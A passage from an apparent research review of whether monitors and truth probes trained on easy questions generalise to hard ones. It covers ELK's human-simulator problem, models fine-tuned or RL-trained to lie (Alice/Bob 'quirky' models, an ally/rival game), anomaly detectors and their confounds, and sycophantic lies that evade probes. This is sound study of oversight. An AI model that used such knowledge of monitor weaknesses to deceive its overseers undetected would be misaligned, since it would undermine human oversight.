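Each term is an accuracy on hard questions, measured after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, or with no examples (zero-shot). If a model gets 50% of hard questions right zero-shot, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 8 of the 10 available points, or 80%. On eighth-grade ARC questions, Hase and colleagues measured accuracies of 83.1% zero-shot, 89.7% with easy examples from grades 3 to 5, and 89.9% with hard examples, so the easy examples recovered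 97%.

The table gives the share recovered by each method. Above 100%, easy examples worked better than hard ones.

| Questions and measure of difficulty | Examples in the prompt | Linear classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 97% | 110% | 114% |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 121% | 108% |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 100% | 98% | 114% |
| MMLU, high school or college | 98% | 69% | 74% |
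| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 72% | 61% | 69% |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 80% | Not applicable | 50% |

The paper's headline range of 70% to 100% is for putting examples in the prompt. Its linear classifier, or probe, is closer to a monitor. For each answer option, Hase and colleagues ran the model on the question followed by that option, then joined the last token's activations from a middle layer and the final layer into one vector z. The probe scores each option as w·z, where w is a vector of learned weights, and picks the highest. It can't be used on GSM8K, which has no answer options. Training the probe on easy questions recovered essentially the full benefit on ARC but only 69% on MMLU and 61% on StrategyQA, so the evidence for probes is somewhat weaker than the headline range suggests.

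These shares are also imprecise. With examples in the prompt, the share was 97% on MMLU, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 59 points, and 72% on StrategyQA, plus or minus 93 points. The StrategyQA interval is wide enough to include no benefit. The classifier was tested on the same few hundred hard questions, so its shares are probably no more precise.

In another experiment with linear classifiers, Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the MMLU training questions, at twice the rate for hard ones as for easy ones, because hard questions are more likely to be mislabelled in practice. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the classifier trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than the one trained on hard questions. Training on easy examples also gave better results more often than not when the researchers assumed that hard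 ones cost twice as much to label, so that the same budget bought half as many.

### What a high share can hide

The recovered share measures how close training on easy questions comes to training on hard ones, so it can be high even when both give poor results. On GSM8K problems that take 6 to 11 steps, easy examples recovered about 80% of the benefit of hard ones, but Llama-2-70B got only 24% of the problems right with easy examples and 28% with hard ones.

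Easy examples can also recover most of the benefit of hard ones and still leave accuracy much lower. On the StrategyQA questions that were hardest for smaller models, accuracy was 27% zero-shot, 67% with easy examples and 84% with hard ones. Easy examples recovered 70% of the benefit but left accuracy 17 points lower than hard examples did.

Conversely, when examples help only a little, a small change in accuracy can produce a large change in the recovered share. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on college science questions. It got 48.3% right with no examples, 51.3% with third-grade examples, 52.2% with eighth-grade examples and 53.6% with college examples. Going from eighth-grade to third-grade examples lowered the share of the college-example gain that was recovered from 74% to 57%, a difference of about five questions out of 603.

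The choice of baseline matters as well. Measured from random guessing, which gets 25% right, the same third-grade examples recover

(51.3 − 25) / (53.6 − 25) ≈ 92%

Guessing is arguably the natural baseline for a probe, because an untrained probe can't do better than that. Measured against this baseline, a probe could have a much higher recovered share than a question-answering model without being more accurate. Anyone comparing these shares also needs the underlying accuracies.

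### Drawing out knowledge the model already has

Hase and colleagues think easy examples draw out knowledge that the model gained in its original training, since ten third-grade questions can't teach it college chemistry. In their view, this works about equally well at every level of difficulty. They suggest that models may represent whether a text is true in a way that doesn't depend on its subject or difficulty, and that the examples encourage the model to rely on this representation. Such a representation would help truth probes, but their experiments don't directly test for one.

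A simpler explanation is that the model learns only the answer format from the examples. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivial examples in the same format, such as a question about the colour of a sunny sky. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format is not the whole explanation. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in its original training. Memorised answers also count as existing knowledge, but drawing them out is little evidence that the model could answer questions nobody has answered.

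If this explanation is right, easy examples can't help with a question when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and a few hard examples wouldn't help much either. The recovered share would then be almost meaningless, because it is one very small benefit divided by another.

### Training across a wider gap

Kordi and colleagues looked at a wider range of difficulty. They ranked the questions in six collections by difficulty, using results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each collection. Their formula, the Rasch model, gives a language model with ability 1 a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −2, but only a 12% chance at difficulty 3. They rejected more elaborate formulas partly because one gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model could answer.

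They divided each collection into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest, then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training Qwen2.5-14B on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the results quickly got worse from about the middle of the scale. Training generally helped most with questions of similar difficulty. When the difficulty gap was wide, it sometimes pushed accuracy below the zero-shot level.

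On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference to the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed almost none.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found a similar weakness with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it solutions to copy. They trained separate models on five difficulty levels of mathematics problems. The models trained on easy levels struggled with harder ones, while those trained on hard levels also did well on easy ones. The models' average scores over all five levels were nearly identical, so the averages hid the problem. Memorisation may explain part of the difference between levels, because this comparison tested each model on its own training problems as well as the others'.

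### How both findings can be right

Hase and colleagues mostly sorted questions by what people find hard, and Kordi and colleagues by what models find hard. The two kinds of difficulty are only weakly related. In Kordi and colleagues' data, the human measures that correlated most strongly with model difficulty were answer length on MATH (0.56) and number of reasoning steps on GSM8K (0.49). The correlation was −0.08 for number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

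Questions from a single school grade therefore span almost the whole range of difficulty for models. An "easy" training set chosen by grade probably includes many questions that are hard for models, which would make the gap in difficulty between training and testing smaller than it appears. A developer who labels whatever people can reliably answer would get a similar mixture, and is in that respect closer to the situation Hase and colleagues studied.

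But this can't be the whole explanation. When Hase and colleagues sorted questions by how well smaller models answered them, easy examples in the prompt still recovered 70% to 116% of the benefit. That comparison used the easiest and hardest 30% of questions, a coarser split than tenths, so the size of the difficulty gap may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

The two papers also compare easy training with different baselines. Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over zero-shot accuracy. They left out each model's score on its own training bin, so they didn't measure how much training on the hardest questions would help with other questions just as hard. If easy training doesn't improve accuracy on the hardest questions, either it failed to transfer or no training would have helped. The flat results on ARC suggest that no training would have helped much on that collection. On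 MMLU-Pro, training on questions of similar difficulty did help, so easy training missed a possible gain.

The studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues used a model without instruction training, which solved only about 5% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and had a lot to gain from any examples. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions. They updated every weight over five passes through the data, with as few as about 75 questions in a bin. Training this way can damage abilities a model already has, which may partly explain why accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. Training a probe doesn't change the model, so such damage is less of a concern for probes than the loss of benefit when training and test questions are further apart in difficulty.

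### Whether judging answers transfers better than producing them

A monitor judges answers, which may be easier to learn from easy examples than producing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained evaluators on competition mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. These evaluators are language models with an added output that scores a solution's steps, its final answer or both.

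Sun and colleagues mainly used the scores in weighted voting. A second model, the generator, writes many solutions to a problem, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Suppose four solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while three give 15 and score 0.6 each. The answer 15 wins with a total score of 1.8 to 0.8, although 12 would win a majority vote.

Weighted voting beat majority voting by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do, but this doesn't follow. Majority voting already gets more of the easy problems right, so an equally good evaluator has fewer mistakes to correct there. Sun and colleagues also judged the evaluators mainly by the accuracy of the final vote, not by how often the evaluators scored individual steps correctly. And the generators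 transferred fairly well too. On a test covering all difficulty levels, a 34-billion-parameter generator trained only on easy problems got 32.2% right, compared with 35.4% for one trained on every level.

Using the evaluators as a source of reward helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In the best run with one dataset, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. With another dataset and a different training algorithm, accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7% when the training included them. The evaluator was the only source of reward for these hard problems.

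Accuracy on programming problems also improved but stayed low. When the evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of fully solved problems rose from 3.3% to 10.7% at the middle level of difficulty and from 0% to 3% at the hardest. These models are weak by current standards, and a stronger generator would give an evaluator more correct solutions to choose from.

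Later work supports parts of the idea. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model can learn to verify solutions without learning to generate them. One of its examples is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. But this argument doesn't show that a verifier trained on easy problems will work on hard ones.

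*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) applies a reward model trained for mathematics to answers that fixed rules have trouble checking. It reports that reward models can generalise to such answers, but that neither reward models nor rules are sufficient alone. So it is plausible that evaluators transfer better than generators, but there is little evidence that they do so in general.

### What the results imply for monitors

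The linear classifier's results are encouraging because a direction learned from easy questions can still pick out right answers to hard ones. But the classifier only has to compare answers to the same question, so it still chooses correctly if difficulty lowers every answer's score by the same amount. That shift could make a monitor with a fixed threshold unreliable.

Weighted voting has a similar advantage, since halving every score for a hard problem leaves the winner unchanged. Neither method tests whether a threshold chosen on easy questions still works on hard ones. When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, a monitor could avoid relying on a threshold by scoring all of them and flagging the model if its answer doesn't score highest. For open-ended questions, someone would first have to supply plausible alternatives.

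A classifier can also be right fairly often and still not be accurate enough to catch a model's mistakes. Even when trained on examples from all levels, the linear classifier got 53% of the MMLU science and mathematics questions right, while the model got 57% right with ten examples in its prompt. When only one of them was right, it was therefore more often the model, so a monitor that relied on the classifier would have raised false alarms more often than it caught errors.

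All of these experiments also trained or prompted the model to give correct answers. But a monitor may have to work when a model has the right answer and gives a different one. Researchers study this case by testing truth probes on deliberately untruthful models.

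## Truth probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

A truth probe trained on easy questions can fail on hard ones even when every training label is correct and the model's activations contain the right answers. The probe may have learned to detect what the model will answer or what a person would believe, rather than what is true, because all three usually match on easy questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem, and later researchers have tried to find out how serious it is in practice.

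### When truth and belief give the same labels

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. The AI includes a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. They want to add a "reporter" that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can label only simple scenarios, so they would train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

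One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers questions using the prediction model's internal representation of the vault. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video.

| Case | What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | What a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | A thief carries it out in full view | No | No |
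| Hard | A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | No | Yes |
| Hard | The AI moves it to a hidden safe inside the vault | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers on the easy examples, so they have the same training error, and more easy examples wouldn't help tell them apart. Mistakes in the labels would even give the human simulator a lower training error than the other reporter, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

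Christiano and colleagues think training might well produce the direct translator, since the prediction model already has to represent what is going on in the vault. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and early the next year their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for one. *ELK prize results* describes the main kinds of proposal among the 197 entries and gives a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the prediction model's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would consider possible.

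The problem is narrower for a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations and so can't simulate a person's reasoning. It can learn "what a person would believe" only if the model already represents that. Unfortunately, such a representation would help a model predict human writing, which is what it is trained to do.

### A probe that learned the wrong target

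In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu gives an example of a probe learning the wrong target. In a game, the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn to detect either one.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The required answer in those conversations is the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit, so the activations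 still contained that information.

Testing the probe on more ally conversations wouldn't have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, the one mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other reached 0.986. A probe can also learn the right target. In a version of Mistral-7B that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.969 for the true bit.

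The game has some limits. The successful probes may only have read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, and rival conversations are no harder than ally ones.

### Alice, Bob and the hardest quarter

Mallen and colleagues ran the first direct test of truth probes on questions that are harder than the training questions and that the model answers untruthfully. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, five on arithmetic and the others on subjects such as science, geography, book authorship and the sentiment of product reviews. Each question has a correct label and a label from a faulty but systematic rule. In the addition dataset, the faulty rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. In the hemisphere dataset, it puts a city in the Northern Hemisphere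 if the city is east of Greenwich.

They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. This produced 96 "quirky" models that follow the correct labels for Alice and the faulty ones for Bob. In the main experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. On these hard questions, a probe's output should match Bob's faulty labels if it had learned what the model would answer, and the correct labels if it had learned the truth.

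They compared seven linear methods. Three read the activation at the end of the prompt:

- Logistic regression.
- The difference between the average activations for true and false examples.
- Linear discriminant analysis, which also takes into account how the coordinates vary together.

The other four methods use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. Two of them apply logistic regression and the difference of averages to these pairs. The remaining two find a direction without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction that gives the two copies confident probabilities adding up to about 1. Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true", so Mallen and colleagues used labelled easy questions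 to decide.

The choice of layer also matters. Probes in middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts, but some in later layers followed his answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer ℓ that satisfies

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

measured on the same kind of questions as the training data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. An operator can apply this rule without any hard labels. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it after seeing which layers generalised well, so their results may be slightly flattering.

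### How much the probes recovered

They report the results as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term is an AUROC for telling true from false on hard questions. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in his contexts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's. The formula resembles Hase and colleagues' Supervision Gap Recovered, but its floor is an untruthful model instead of an untrained one. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87, and the best method's AUROC 0.79:

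(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The paper's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 75%. To see how much of the shortfall comes from difficulty, we can compare this with probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on Alice's questions of all difficulties and tested on Bob's questions of all difficulties:

| Method | All difficulties | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|
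| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of averages | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

Every method lost between 7 and 14 percentage points. The best one lost 14, which amounts to about 0.05 in AUROC, so most of what the probe had learned carried over to harder questions.

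But a probe that recovers three quarters of the gap is still a weak monitor. If the scores of true and false statements follow normal curves with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.79, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of true statements catches only about 12% of false ones. At the ceiling of 0.87, it catches only about 23%. These conversions are rough because the AUROCs are averages over very different datasets.

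### Datasets that behave differently

The average also hides large differences between datasets. For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the shares were as follows:

| Dataset | All difficulties | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hemispheres | 91% | 92% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 92% | 92% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
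| Squaring | 80% | 75% |
| Modular addition | 71% | 73% |
| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 77% | 40% |

Most of the loss from moving to hard questions occurs on subtraction and SciQ. On five of the nine datasets, the loss is five points or less.

Logistic regression's poor result on subtraction seems to be partly due to the method. The difference of averages recovered 69% of the gap there, so the activations contained more information about the answer than logistic regression recovered. On SciQ, every method recovered less than half of the gap.

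Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a likely reason when they reused these datasets. In SciQ, the correct label was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A probe trained on the easy questions would have had almost no false examples to learn from. This split could have arisen if the small models that Mallen and colleagues used to rate difficulty tended to answer "yes", because questions with the answer "yes" would have looked easy and the rest hard. Anyone who sorts questions by models' errors should check that this hasn't also sorted them by label.

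The table leaves out the population, capitals and authors datasets. All the easy population questions had the same label, so Mallen and colleagues couldn't train a probe on them. For capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe whose AUROC was about 0.04 below the floor got a recovered share of −103%. For authors, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, and the shares ranged from −1,947% to 538% for probes trained on easy questions. The models had barely learned Bob's rule on capitals and authors, which left almost no gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall share to keep such values from dominating it.

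### Unsupervised probes, wording and model capability

CCS and CRC don't need labels to find a direction, so they can be trained directly on hard questions even when hard labels are scarce. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them on questions of every difficulty, with both Alice and Bob in the prompts, the recovered share fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for CRC. It fell even though the researchers used correct labels for the hard questions to decide which end of the direction meant "true". With both characters in the data, other differences between the prompts may have become easier to find than truth.

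Unsupervised probes were less accurate overall, but their performance on easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard questions. Supervised probes that did equally well on easy questions could do very differently on hard ones. An operator without labels for hard questions would value the unsupervised probes' predictability.

Most methods did worse when the wording varied. When Mallen and colleagues phrased Mistral 7B's questions in many ways instead of one, the average recovered share fell from 63% to 41%. The share for CCS fell from 67% to −1%, but for logistic regression on contrast pairs it fell only from 87% to 83%.

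The recovered share rose with the base model's capability. For logistic regression on contrast pairs, it was 87% for Mistral 7B and averaged 75% across all the models. The trend is encouraging because monitors will matter most for capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that whether a truth probe generalises depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

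### Flagging unusual behaviour

An operator could also give up on extracting the right answer and just check whether the model is behaving unusually. Mallen and colleagues collected the truth probes' outputs from all the layers into a vector x. They calculated the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from normal:

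D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single layer, this distance is the number of standard deviations between the output and the average. If the average output is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an output of 0.5 is 3 standard deviations away. With several layers, the distance is also large for unusual combinations of outputs, such as a high output in a middle layer and a low one in a late layer. We might expect that combination when a model represents the right answer but is about to give a wrong one.

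The detector needs no examples of untruthful answers. Its best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most datasets, and the main exceptions were capitals, SciQ and authors.

However, this AUROC compares hard questions only with each other, while the detector's baseline for normal comes entirely from easy ones. This is why Mallen and colleagues are cautious about thresholds. If difficulty alone increases the distance, a threshold set on Alice's easy questions could flag many of her hard ones too. Setting the threshold on unlabelled hard questions would partly solve this, but only if untruthful answers are rare among them.

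Johnston and colleagues also found that every normal prompt in the original datasets contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 that signal correct answers and 16 that signal faulty ones, and tested the detectors on names they hadn't been trained on. In Mistral 7B, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition.

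Their detectors also responded to the faulty mode in general rather than to wrong answers. With Mistral 7B, a detector that applied the same distance formula directly to activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where both kinds of character would give the same answer, and 0.79 where their answers would differ. It was therefore just as likely to flag a Bob-like character who was right as one who was wrong. This could still be a useful warning that the model has changed its behaviour, but it doesn't identify the false answers.

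Detection was worse in the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Average AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five datasets, which is no better than guessing. On three of those five, the model hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and review sentiment, but most of the detectors still failed there.

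### Harder calculations instead of harder examples

In most of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, the hard questions require the same kind of work as the easy ones, with larger numbers or more obscure cities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, instead made the calculation longer, and their probes transferred much less well. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, without training it to give false answers, and tested whether probes could distinguish true from false statements in the prompt.

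Some of their statements give the number of cities on a list in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but in a form that the first probe couldn't detect. Two-city statements may have been poor training data because a model can check them without counting, by looking up each city separately. Probe accuracy began to fall at lists of three cities, even when the probes were trained on such lists.

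The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on calculations with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, had an AUROC below 0.65 on calculations with three. But even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the calculation was correct. The model couldn't write out intermediate steps, so it may not have worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how often the model could judge these statements correctly, and the harder statements are also longer.

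Their results also show a risk in choosing the earliest informative layer, since a layer chosen on easy facts may come too early to read the truth of harder statements. Probes trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC near zero on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They transferred well to negated statements only from the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues' rule would have picked a layer around 4, where the probe hadn't yet separated truth from the presence of the word "not". For counting and arithmetic, truth became readable later still.

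The two studies also used different kinds of models. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the dataset they then tested it on, which may have taught it to represent the correct answer in the same way on easy and hard questions. Poulis and colleagues used general-purpose models, which are closer to what an operator would have.

### Features that stand out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a dataset contains something that a model represents more prominently than truth. One of its methods is a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another. The paper compares this probe with CCS, ensembles of probes, and several ways of prompting, using Llama 3.1 models without chat training.

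In one test, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a sentence in which a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

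In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except some of the ensembles gave scores that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The first result is close to the failure Christiano and colleagues described, because a character's agreement is one kind of belief. But the second suggests that belief is only one of many features a probe might pick up instead of truth.

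The probe trained on number comparisons did surprisingly well at a very different task, detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion one, even though CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75 with the smaller model. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that transfer improves with capability, but the comparison covers only two models and one task.

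Probes can still learn the wrong target in larger models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues report in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. The tasks were of similar difficulty, so the type of falsehood caused the failure. Probes transferred to sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training changed how the models represent sycophancy.

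### Questions that people can still answer

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of Mallen and colleagues' probing experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Johnston and colleagues repeated only the anomaly detection, and the other recent studies mostly used models from 2024 and didn't combine harder questions with a model trained to give wrong answers. It is unknown whether the trend with capability continues in current models, which are far stronger than a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

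The experiment also tests only part of the original argument. A person with a calculator or an atlas can answer most of Mallen and colleagues' hard questions, so "what is true" and "what a careful person would believe" give the same labels on them, as they do on the easy questions. The results are good evidence that middle-layer probes can track something other than the model's own answer, but they can't show whether that something is truth or informed human belief. To separate the two, researchers would need questions that careful people confidently get wrong but that someone can answer correctly.

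The errors are artificial as well. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer in two separate ways, depending on the name in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a single method for every question, giving answers that match the truth wherever people can check them and depart from it elsewhere. The model would then have no truthful mode for the probe to learn from and no unusual mode for an anomaly detector to flag.

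The model may also have no settled answer to some hard questions. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of solutions to mathematics problems and political value judgments. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the value judgments, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every unsupervised or easy-trained method, less than 60% of the variation came from the mathematics, although some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics. An operator who applied such a probe to an open research question could therefore get a confident score even if the model had no settled answer.

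## Probes that predict the model's own mistakes

A correctness probe is meant to predict whether a model is likely to answer a question wrongly, which would help even when nobody knows the right answer. Its labels record whether a particular model answered each question correctly, while a truth probe's labels record whether a statement is true, whoever made it. For example, Mistral 7B gives 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, so the question is labeled incorrect for Mistral but correct for any model that gives the right year.

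A correctness probe can use the model's activations on the question alone, before the model answers. Those activations don't need to contain the right answer, only some sign that the model will fail, so the probe could be useful on problems the model can't solve. But its training data must include failures, and a strong model rarely fails on the easy questions that people can label with little effort.

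### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, then marked the model's answer. Their probe's direction is the average activation before right answers minus the average before wrong ones. The researchers then applied the trivia probe to other kinds of question without retraining it:

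| Test questions | AUROC, lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The model tended to answer the lowest-scoring questions with "I don't know", so the probe seems to measure something like confidence.

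Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that models may represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematics. However, the probe worked well on arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain its poor performance on GSM8K. GSM8K problems take several steps, but they are also longer and written as stories, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

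The activations did contain some information about success on GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. The trivia probe failed to transfer, although the GSM8K probe was also weak. Part of the failure came from the choice of layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for trivia was layer 76 of 80, where the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.50. At layer 32 it was 0.63, but finding that layer required GSM8K labels.

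Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. But at the threshold chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of them correctly, compared with 77% for a probe trained on city questions.

### From easier to harder mathematics

*No Answer Needed* changes the subject and the difficulty together. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, from February 2026, comes closer to isolating difficulty, because it includes probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems. These probes also read only the question. The table gives their AUROC on MATH, next to that of probes trained on MATH itself:

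| Model | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Training probes on easier problems lowered their performance by only 0.05 to 0.08 for the three ordinary Qwen models, but by 0.15 to 0.31 for the models that reason at length. The information was present in every case, so the drops occurred because the probes transferred poorly to harder problems.

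Difficulty may not be the only reason probes trained on GSM8K transferred less well to MATH. Competition problems use more formal notation than word problems do, and a model that rarely fails on GSM8K gives a probe few failures to learn from. GPT-OSS at medium effort got only about 7% of GSM8K problems wrong. Probes transferred better from MATH to GSM8K. For every model except the DeepSeek one, they came within about 0.05 of probes trained on GSM8K, and sometimes beat them. MATH has a wider range of difficulty and more failures, which may matter more than whether its problems are hard. An operator could therefore collect labelled failures wherever they are available instead of more easy successes.

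### Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of the GPT-OSS model described earlier, has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. On about 3,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares how well linear probes predict two things: how hard students found each problem, and how often the model solved it. These are the rank correlations, with a prediction from the problem's word frequencies for comparison:

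| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probe can read how hard a problem is for humans at every setting, but the model's own success becomes harder to predict as it reasons for longer. Predictions from word frequencies worsen almost as much as the probe's, even though the problems stay the same. This suggests that the model's success became less predictable, rather than that its activations stopped encoding it.

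Some of the fall is an artefact of the measure. GPT-OSS's accuracy on these problems rises from 60% at low effort to 84% at high effort, so more problems tie for the top success rate and there is less to rank. In the extreme case where the model solves each problem either always or never, a perfect predictor's rank correlation would be

√(3p(1 − p))

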